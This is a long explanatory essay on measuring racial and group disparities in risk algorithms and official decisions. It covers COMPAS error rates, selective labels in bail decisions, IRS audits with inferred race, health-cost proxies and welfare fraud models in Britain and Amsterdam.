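In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested. If a tool had a hit rate and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. Much of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates.

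Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for a risk score: it is calibrated in each group, it has the same average in both groups among people who have the outcome, and it has the same average in both groups among people who do not. They proved that when base rates differ, only a tool that predicts perfectly can meet all three. They also showed that a tool can come close to meeting them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

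The theorem does not establish which standard matters more. Chouldechova explains why someone might care about error rates even when a tool is calibrated. If every defendant with a high score spent ten extra days in jail, then under ProPublica's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would spend an average of 4.5 extra days in jail, compared with 2.3 for their White counterparts.

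Error rates also have a practical advantage over hit rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the rearrest rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the hit rates but had little effect on the error rates, because even when a dataset contains too many rearrested people, the share of them with high scores can be correct.

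### When the records lack some outcomes

A court can find out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only by releasing that person. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*: the records contain outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. In the benefits system, only the claims the model flagged have recorded outcomes. Among those claims, the model therefore flagged 100% of the wrongful ones and 100% of the honest ones in both groups, so an auditor who used only them would learn nothing about its error rates.

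The error is harder to notice when somebody else's decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that minimising the gap among accepted people may produce a system that conceals the gap in the whole population. A developer could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but any errors in those predictions would carry over into the measured gap.

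Selective labels can also affect what a model learns. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black pedestrians look identical in police records. In each group, 200 people behave suspiciously and 40% of them carry contraband, as do 5% of the other 800. Officers see the behaviour but do not record it. They search only the suspicious White pedestrians but all the Black pedestrians. They find contraband on 80 of the 200 White pedestrians they search (40%) and 120 of the 1,000 Black pedestrians (12%). A model trained on these searches would rate the White pedestrians as riskier, although 12% of each group carry contraband.

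In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this bias reversal. They proved that more bias against a group leads the model to predict lower risk for that group, if officers act on information missing from the data and record search results accurately. The result depends on how developers treat the people officers did not search. If developers count them all as carrying nothing, the rate for White pedestrians falls to 8% and the model inherits the officers' bias against Black pedestrians.

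### Measuring a bail algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated the error rates of a bail algorithm without knowing how every defendant would have behaved if released. They used 595,186 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 268 judges.

The researchers built the algorithm themselves to predict whether a defendant, if released, would commit misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). They trained it on the defendants judges had released, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set a single cutoff on predicted risk so that the algorithm would recommend releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that judges had released.

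The algorithm recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Some of this gap could arise because the groups differ in the share of people who would misbehave if released. The researchers therefore compared defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning that both would misbehave or neither would.

Let s be the share recommended for release among defendants who would not misbehave, and u the share among those who would. Let m be the share of all defendants who would misbehave. The subscripts w and b stand for White and Black. The gap at equal misconduct potential is

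Δ = (s_w − s_b)(1 − m) + (u_w − u_b)m.

This is an average of the gaps among the two kinds of defendant, weighted by how common each kind is. To calculate s and u for a racial group r, the auditor needs three quantities. R_r is the share of the group that the algorithm recommends for release, which the auditor can observe. The other two are unknown: m_r, the share of the group who would misbehave, and j_r, the share who would misbehave and whom the algorithm recommends for release. Then

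u_r = j_r / m_r and s_r = (R_r − j_r) / (1 − m_r).

With two racial groups, this leaves four unknown quantities: m_w, m_b, j_w and j_b.

The researchers estimated them by comparing judges. New York assigns judges almost at random among defendants who appear at the same court and time, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of White defendants, and 27%, 29% and 31% of the people they release misbehave, respectively. The misconduct rate rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. If the pattern continues, it would reach 33% for a judge who released everyone. No outcomes would be missing for that judge, so 33% is the estimate of m_w.

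To estimate j_w, the auditor repeats the calculation using the share of released defendants who misbehaved and whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Doing both calculations for Black defendants gives the other two unknowns.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would misbehave if released (m) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would misbehave and are recommended for release (j) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
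| Recommended for release (R) | about 78% | about 68% |
| Recommended, among those who would misbehave (u) | about 65% | about 49% |
| Recommended, among those who would not (s) | about 85% | about 83% |

The first two rows come from the paper, and the others are approximations based on its other figures. About 39% of all defendants would misbehave, so the weighted gap is about 8 points. Arnold and colleagues' exact estimate is 7.9 points, or 76% of the original gap. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used bail tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

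Most of the 7.9-point gap comes from defendants who would misbehave. Among them, the algorithm recommends release for a much larger share of White defendants than Black defendants. The gap among defendants who would not misbehave is small and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence of leniency toward White defendants who would misbehave than of harshness toward Black defendants who would not.

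Correcting for selective labels made little difference. An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower than the corrected one. This may be because New York judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so most outcomes were available. An auditor of the benefits system has outcomes for only an eighth of claims, and the model being audited selected all of those claims.

### What the estimate assumes

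The method requires judges to see comparable defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, checked this in a companion study of the judges' own decisions. They tested whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was. If assignment were random, a relationship at least as strong as the one they found would occur about 30% of the time for White defendants and 10% of the time for Black defendants, so they did not reject random assignment. They also assumed that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, which they acknowledge nobody can test.

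No judge in the data released everyone, so the estimates also depend on how the researchers extended the trend.

| Shape of the trend | Estimated misconduct risk, White | Estimated misconduct risk, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Flexible curve fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% |

The difference in risk between the groups ranges from 6.2 to 9.0 points. Arnold and colleagues chose the flexible curve, which gave the smallest estimate of the judges' disparity. To test the method, they predicted each defendant's misconduct from recorded facts and used only the released defendants to estimate the average prediction for everyone. The estimates came close to the true averages, which they could calculate because they had a prediction for every defendant. This is encouraging, but the test can't show whether the method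 also works for risk factors that judges noticed and nobody recorded.

Unlike the simplest version of the marginal outcome test, the method does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. It does require a reliable record of misconduct, and an arrest may reflect police behaviour as well as the defendant's. New York law also required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so a measure of misconduct that includes new arrests applies a somewhat different standard.

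Arnold and colleagues suggest using the method wherever officials such as benefits examiners receive cases almost at random and vary in how often they act. A single model with a fixed cutoff lacks this variation, but the benefits department could create it by randomly assigning claims to different cutoffs.

### A single rule can produce unequal error rates

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel argue in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that this measure is unsuitable for detecting disparate impact because, like hit rates, it suffers from infra-marginality. They imagine a judge who knows every defendant's risk exactly. Low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of violating the terms of release, and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. The judge releases all low-risk defendants and detains all high-risk defendants, regardless of group.

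| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants, all released | 70 | 60 |
| High-risk defendants, all detained | 30 | 40 |
| Released, among those who would not violate | 63 of 81 (78%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |
| Released, among those who would violate | 7 of 19 (37%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

The measure gives a gap of about 9 points against group 2, although the judge applied the same rule to everyone. Adjusting for the true outcome removes very little of the raw 10-point gap in release rates because the outcome is a weak indicator of a person's risk. Most high-risk defendants would not violate their terms, and the comparison groups them with low-risk defendants who also would not.

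The invented benefits system has the same problem. In the even-handed account, where the model applies a single threshold, it flags 10.5% of honest claimants in B and 6.4% in A, and catches 76% of wrongful claims in B and 69% in A. The weighted gap is 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 points in the account where the model is biased. An auditor who knew every claimant's true outcome would therefore find a substantial gap in both accounts.

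The New York algorithm applies one cutoff to predicted risk and has no information about race. The estimates above imply that about 55% of the White defendants it would detain, and 70% of the Black defendants, would have misbehaved if released. Under an outcome test, the lower hit rate for White defendants would suggest bias against them. Gaebler and Goel's robust test would be inconclusive, because Black defendants have both the higher detention rate and the higher hit rate. The 7.9-point gap is therefore not evidence that the algorithm holds Black defendants to a stricter standard of risk.

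Grossman and colleagues also see a conflict with disparate impact law, because the judge in their example is pursuing the legitimate purpose of public safety as well as anyone could. To reduce the measured gap, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally requires different risk thresholds for different races. For example, it might detain White defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

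In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long goes further and argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. He imagines officials who use the same risk scores to decide who receives a cash grant. Because Black defendants have a higher rearrest rate, equalising false positive rates would require officials to set a higher threshold for them, making the grant harder for them to get.

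The legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats unequal error rates as a reason to investigate further. Grossman and colleagues reply that a gap in decision rates already serves this purpose, because courts use it and most people understand that it could have an innocent explanation. They worry that judges without statistical training would read more into a gap in error rates.

### The case for comparing equal outcomes

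A single risk threshold can be unfair if the information behind it is worse for one group. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 200 in each are wrongful. Its records on the first group are good enough to identify exactly which 200 claims are wrongful. Its records on the second group only allow it to narrow the search to 400 claims, half of them wrongful. The office investigates every claim with at least a 40% risk of being wrongful. It therefore investigates none of the 800 honest claimants in the first group, but 200 of the 800 in the second.

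The office applied the same threshold to everyone, and the base rates are equal. Under Grossman and colleagues' approach, the result would be acceptable if the office had no better way to estimate risk. But comparing people with the same true outcome shows that honest people in one group are treated worse because of the office's poor records. Arnold and colleagues also argue that their measure fits *Griggs v. Duke Power*, because the court cared whether the diploma requirement predicted how well people did the job. On this view, auditors should compare people who would perform equally well, even if their paperwork differs.

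The data an algorithm uses can also be misleading. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) found that Black defendants in New York were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. Past discrimination by police or prosecutors could produce this pattern. An algorithm that treats convictions as a sign of risk would then tend to give Black defendants higher risk scores than White defendants who would behave the same way.

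The researchers removed these differences from the inputs. Suppose Black defendants average 0.4 more convictions than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. The developer would subtract 0.4 from each Black defendant's count before training the algorithm, and adjust every other input by its own average difference. A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted algorithm had no such gap, and its average squared prediction error was 12.1% lower.

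This weakens the claim that equalising treatment in this sense must make decisions worse. But accuracy improved because the researchers also corrected for selective labels. An algorithm that made the same correction and could use the same information, including race, without restriction would be at least as accurate. The adjustment also gives different scores to Black and White defendants with identical records, which could count as disparate treatment. Arnold and colleagues say the adjustment's legal status is unclear.

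The disagreement is partly about who should bear the consequences of imperfect information, and a better estimate of the base rate would not settle that question. Grossman and colleagues judge a decision by the best estimate of risk available at the time. Arnold and colleagues judge it by how the person would actually have behaved, so they count a gap caused by poor or distorted information as discrimination.

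### Bounds on an unknown base rate

An auditor who cannot estimate base rates may still be able to draw conclusions that hold for any plausible value. In the benefits system, the true positive rate in A is 400 flags divided by the number of wrongful claims, and the false positive rate is 600 flags divided by the number of honest claims. In B, the numerators are 525 and 975.

| Assumed base rates | Wrongful claims caught | Honest claimants flagged |
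|---|---|---|
| 8% in A and 12% in B | 50% in A, 44% in B | 6.5% in A, 11.1% in B |
| 8% in both groups | 50% in A, 66% in B | 6.5% in A, 10.6% in B |

The model catches a smaller share of wrongful claims in B than in A if B's base rate is 12%, but a larger share if it is 8%. The shares are equal when B has about 1.31 times as many wrongful claims as A (525/400). People who disagree about base rates could therefore reasonably disagree about which group's wrongful claims are more likely to go undetected.

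They have much less room to disagree about honest claimants. B's false positive rate is lowest if every unflagged claim in B is honest, in which case the model flagged 975 of 9,475 honest claimants, or 10.3%. A's rate could reach that level only if about 42% of its claims were wrongful, leaving about 5,830 honest claimants.

We can rule this out by making the modest assumption that unflagged claims in A are no more likely to be wrongful than flagged ones. The base rate in A then can't be above its hit rate of 40%, so honest claimants in B are more likely to be investigated than honest claimants in A, whatever the exact base rates. This still doesn't show that the model applies a lower threshold to B, since the same gap appears in the even-handed account.

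Arnold and colleagues used similar bounds to test their results for New York's judges, who released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants appearing at the same court and time. After adjusting for misconduct potential, they estimated a gap of 4.2 points. They considered every possible way the detained defendants might have behaved if released, from none misbehaving to all misbehaving. Across that range, the overall misconduct risk would run from 20.4% to 43.7% for White defendants and from 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants.

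If White defendants' risk is 34.6%, as the researchers estimated, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the judges' gap to disappear. That is close to the maximum possible, and the difference in risk would be 17 points instead of the estimated 9. Data from lenient judges narrow the range further because fewer outcomes are missing. At a release rate of 80%, the judges' gap must be between 2 and 9 points, and at 90%, between 4 and 7. These bounds rely on near-random assignment but do not require guessing what outcomes a judge who released everybody would see.

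### Looking for a better rule

An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking whether a less discriminatory rule would work at least as well. Courts consider the same question in the final stage of an American disparate impact case. Grossman and colleagues looked for such rules using data on about 1.5 million California police stops from 2022. They found that searching only people above a chosen level of estimated risk could recover more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. But they had to estimate the risk for people officers had not searched.

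In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show how to compare algorithms without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the gap between the groups' decision rates. The auditor first treats the current algorithm as right in every case without a recorded outcome, which is the most favorable assumption for it. If another algorithm still makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap, it will do so whatever the missing outcomes are.

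For example, suppose an auditor of the benefits system can separate the flagged claims into high-risk and medium-risk ones, and proposes flagging only the high-risk ones.

| Effect of no longer flagging medium-risk claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of honest claimants avoided | 300 | 675 |
| Additional wrongful claims missed | 100 | 225 |
| Net reduction in errors | 200 | 450 |

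The new rule would flag 600 claims in each group, so the gap in flag rates would disappear. This result assumes that a missed wrongful claim is no worse than a needless investigation. It holds however many of the unflagged claims are wrongful, because neither rule flags them. If the department considered a missed wrongful claim more than three times as bad as a needless investigation, it would have a reason to keep flagging medium-risk claims. The two sides would then be arguing about how bad each kind of error is, and both could accept the same figures.

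Liu and colleagues' general theorem requires some recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it would not cover the whole benefits system, where nobody has checked any low-risk claims. They also give a method that measures the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness more precisely. The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, those with a recorded outcome are as likely to have misbehaved as those without one. It also requires every type of person to have some chance of having their outcome recorded. A model with a fixed cutoff breaks this second condition if investigators check only the claims it flags.

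## When the outcome itself is disputed

An agency can find out the missing outcomes for people a system did not select by checking people at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits randomly chosen taxpayers every year. Random audits can establish how common each kind of mistake is in each group, but people may still disagree about which mistakes the agency should look for.

### Tax audits without a record of race

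In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS selected 780,627 of them (0.53%) for ordinary audits. They also used 71,878 audits of returns that the IRS picked at random between 2010 and 2014. The researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

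The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. The method starts with the odds that any taxpayer is Black and multiplies them by three ratios:

odds = national odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio.

Each ratio compares how common the name or address is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the national odds are 12 to 88. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and an address in that neighbourhood four times as common, multiplying the odds by all three ratios gives 288 to 88, or a 77% probability that the taxpayer is Black.

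The multiplication is valid only if names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. That condition doesn't quite hold, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. The researchers therefore checked their estimates against voter records from North Carolina, where about 2.5 million of the taxpayers had stated their race. The estimated probabilities were generally close to the true shares.

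### From probabilities to bounds

Elzayn and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate two estimates of the racial gap, one probably too low and the other probably too high. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each, and the researcher knows only each neighbourhood's racial mix and the figures in the bottom row.

| | Neighbourhood P, 80% Black | Neighbourhood Q, 20% Black |
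|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers audited | 40 of 800 | 8 of 200 |
| Other taxpayers audited | 6 of 200 | 16 of 800 |
| All taxpayers audited | 46 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 |

The true audit rates are 4.8% for Black taxpayers and 2.2% for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. For the low estimate, the researcher assigns 80% of each audit in P and 20% of each audit in Q to Black taxpayers. This gives rates of about 4.2% and 2.8%, a gap of 1.3 points. This estimated gap is too small because the method assumes that Black taxpayers and their neighbours face the same audit rate.

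For the high estimate, the researcher draws a straight line through the two neighbourhoods. The audit rate rises by 2.2 points as the Black share rises from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by about 3.7 points from 0% to 100%. This estimate is too high because taxpayers of either race face a higher audit rate in P than in Q, and the researcher's method includes that difference in the racial gap.

In general, let Y be 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 otherwise, let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise, and let b be the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. If D is the true gap, then in a large sample

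low estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

high estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If only one is positive, both estimates could be too high or both too low.

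The researchers found that both covariances were positive in North Carolina and obtained similar results in six other states. For the whole country, the low estimate of the gap was 0.81 percentage points (1.24% versus 0.43%) and the high estimate was 1.34 percentage points. Without assumptions about the covariances, the researchers could not even have determined from the data which group the IRS audited more often.

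A simpler approach is to label each person with their most likely race and treat the label as correct. In the invented example, this means labelling everyone in P as Black and everyone in Q as not Black, which gives a gap of 2.2 points instead of 2.6. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that such labels mix the groups together and tend to pull estimated gaps towards the majority group's result. Using car insurance prices in North Carolina, it also shows that labelling errors linked to neighbourhood could make a gap look larger. The problem is not limited to tax audits, since American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, and draft insurance rules in Colorado provide for tests that use inferred race.

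Some researchers have looked for conditions that give a single answer instead of a range. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) proves that a single answer is possible in some cases even if nobody observes group membership, and calculates how far errors in the estimated probabilities could shift the result.

### Random audits as a source of base rates

Most of the racial gap in tax audits arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. By the low estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Automated processes select most of these returns for audit without using race, so Elzayn and colleagues are confident that disparate treatment does not explain the gap.

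One possible explanation is that Black claimants underreport more tax. Ordinary audits cannot settle this, because the IRS chose whom to audit. The random audits examine a return almost line by line, and past suspicions do not determine who receives one. They therefore provide a base rate for each group, which the researchers combined with the results of ordinary audits:

Pr(audit | group, amount) = Pr(amount | audit, group) × Pr(audit | group) / Pr(amount | group).

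Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black claimants, and 20% of those it audits have underreported their tax by $2,000 to $3,000. If random audits show that 10% of all Black claimants have done so, the IRS audits 0.20 × 0.03 / 0.10, or 6%, of the Black claimants who underreported by that amount.

Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but within every band of underreporting, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants than for others. This compares people with the same true outcome, and Grossman and colleagues pointed out that such comparisons can show a gap even when everyone faces the same rule. The researchers therefore also simulated which returns the IRS would select if it targeted the largest underreported amounts.

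### Which mistakes should the agency look for?

The answer depends on which amounts the agency counts. *Total underreporting* is all the tax a person should have declared but didn't. *Overclaimed credits* are only the part from claiming too much of the EITC or two similar credits. The researchers ranked the randomly audited returns by each measure and selected the top 1.45%, the share of EITC claimants that the IRS audits. They repeated this with amounts predicted from information available before an audit.

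| How the agency selects returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known exactly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underreporting, known exactly | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS would audit Black claimants more often than others if it looked for overclaimed credits, but less often if it looked for total underreporting.

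People often overclaim credits by listing a child who does not qualify, for example because the child lived elsewhere for most of the year. The random audits found mistakes about dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. But a credit has a maximum ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014), while there is no limit to how much business income someone can hide. The largest total underreporting mostly comes from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

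The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, but public documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The simulation based on predicted overclaims produced nearly the same racial gap as the real audits. The choice of target explains only part of that gap, which would be 1.08 points instead of 1.96 if the IRS knew exactly how much each person had overclaimed. The researchers suggest that prediction errors account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS checks claims about children against birth certificates, which more often lack information about the father when the taxpayer is Black.

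Focusing on credits keeps audit costs down. An audit of an EITC return costs the IRS about $370 on average if the return reports substantial business income and $23 if it does not. Targeting total underreporting would raise the cost of examining EITC returns nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra underreporting detected would exceed the extra cost, and note that Congress does not require the IRS to put credits first.

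Other research favours moving audits away from low-income taxpayers altogether if the aim is revenue. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. But a government may also want to keep ineligible people from receiving a benefit, even if this raises less money. Random audits can measure the consequences of pursuing each aim but can't show which aim is right.

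### Health costs and arrests

If the agency ultimately cares about unpaid tax, overclaimed credits are a *proxy outcome*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest. A model can predict the proxy accurately and still treat one group worse.

The best-known example comes from American health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future spending instead of their medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. An auditor who compared scores only with later spending would have missed this disparity. Removing it would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda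 and Ruiu, 2026) uses this result to argue that auditors should question what a system predicts as well as how well it does so.

Using more information can make a proxy more harmful. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two models trained to predict health spending from synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released. One used 150 facts about each patient. The other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the number of places available.

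They found a similar problem with arrest as a proxy for offending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person may be more likely to be arrested again, yet may have committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model that uses the neighbourhood would then predict arrests better but offending worse. The researchers proved that a linear model predicts the true outcome better without an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, that input is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Checking this condition requires some knowledge of the true outcome. They had to simulate offending, and whether including the neighbourhood helped depended on their assumptions.

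How far arrests differ from offending depends on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violence. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses.

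Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many undetected reoffenders it would take to overturn an audit's conclusion. They assumed that police caught every Black reoffender but missed some White ones. The COMPAS scores in ProPublica's data appeared to be calibrated for rearrest, but 20 undetected White reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would make the scores fail the same test for reoffending. In data from Pennsylvania, a risk score appeared to overestimate the risk for White offenders, a finding that could disappear if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped detection. Both figures assume the pattern of missed arrests that would most easily change the result, so they do not show that either conclusion is wrong.

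The calculation also weakens the argument that unequal base rates explain COMPAS's unequal error rates. Suppose that Black and White defendants reoffended equally often, and police missed about 296 White reoffenders. If the missed reoffenders had the same mix of scores as other White defendants without a new arrest, the false positive rates would still be 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. The share of White reoffenders with low scores would rise from 48% to 55%, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues found that under most assumptions about the scores of undetected reoffenders, the disparities would be larger than they appear in the records.

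Later work has examined who enters the records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that if police arrest Black offenders more often than White offenders with the same history of offending, more of the White offenders will be missing from the data because they were never arrested. Correcting the outcomes of people already in the records would not add the missing people. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) compared several fairness measures across standard datasets and found that differences in decision rates were more robust to such biases than measures that depend on outcomes. It also warns that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can create false confidence.

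### How much unequal recording would change the result?

An auditor can make the same kind of calculation for the invented benefits system, where the recorded hit rates are 40% in group A and 35% in group B (525 of 1,500 flagged claims). If investigators never wrongly confirm an honest claim, then

true hit rate = recorded hit rate / share of wrongful claims that investigators recognise.

Suppose investigators recognise every wrongful claim among those flagged in A but miss one in eight in B. This could happen if people in B more often work for cash, which leaves fewer documents to check. The 525 wrongful claims found in B would then be seven-eighths of the true number, 600. The true hit rate in B would be 40%, the same as in A, and an outcome test using the true rates would show no difference between the groups.

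A much smaller difference in recording between the groups could make the result inconclusive. If investigators had missed only 17 wrongful claims in B, about 3% of the true total, the gap in hit rates would no longer be statistically significant. But if they had missed one in eight wrongful claims in both groups, the true rates would be about 46% and 40%, and the gap would remain.

The errors could reverse the result of a test at the cutoff. If all 75 missed claims were medium-risk, a third of the medium-risk claims in B would be wrongful, compared with a quarter in A. The auditor would then conclude that the model was flagging people in A on weaker evidence. To find out whether investigators had missed that many, the department could recheck a random sample of 100 of the 975 flagged claims they had cleared in B. A thorough recheck should find about eight wrongful claims if the one-in-eight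 figure is right.

### The British welfare model

In its fairness assessment of the Universal Credit Advances model, DWP treats a refusal by staff as confirmed fraud, although a refused applicant can apply again and may still qualify for Universal Credit. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, DWP trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, so past suspicions may also have influenced the model.

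The department considers a result good if a group's flag rate and refusal rate are both higher than the comparison group's, or both lower. This is a weak standard. The model flagged couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and staff refused couples' flagged requests 0.24 times as often. Requests that were flagged and then refused were therefore about 0.20 times as common among couples. The department counts this result as consistent, although an outcome test would suggest that the model flags couples on much weaker evidence. Gaebler and Goel's robust test would be inconclusive because both rates are lower for couples.

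DWP also warns that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Some refused requests recorded as coming from non-UK nationals or young people may therefore have come from people in neither group, which makes comparisons by recorded characteristics harder to interpret.

The department combines its random sample of low-risk requests with a sample of high-risk ones, and reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as this control sample. The same checks could show how often staff refuse unflagged requests from each group, if the samples are large enough. These rates would help settle the dispute about base rates, but the published assessment doesn't include them.

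Computer Weekly reported that the department's internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined, including disability and marital status. Big Brother Watch says internal documents also show disparities in several of the department's pilot tools.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam spent several years developing Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age.

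The training data did not resemble the people the model would assess. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the past cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for the original model and calculated several measures of fairness.

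| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 26% | 44% |

The outcome test would suggest bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were wrong more often. The other measures point to worse treatment of non-Dutch applicants. These figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, but those base rates come from the same labels that the city considered subjective.

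The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An auditor can calculate this measure without knowing whether unflagged people's claims were wrongful. In the invented benefits system, it is 6% in A (600 of 10,000) and 9.75% in B (975 of 10,000). If investigators had missed one in eight wrongful claims in B, B's true figure would still be 9%. The measure is therefore much less sensitive to unequal recording than the comparison of hit rates. But it cannot show whether the model applied different thresholds, and it rises with the number of borderline cases in a group.

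Before using the model for real decisions, Amsterdam ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and asked experts to reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch applicants, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants.

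The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not. In tests, this nearly removed the gap. But when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 applications in a 2023 pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

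The pilot may have been too small to show that the bias had reversed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (z is about 1.3). The poor overall performance would still have been a reason to stop.

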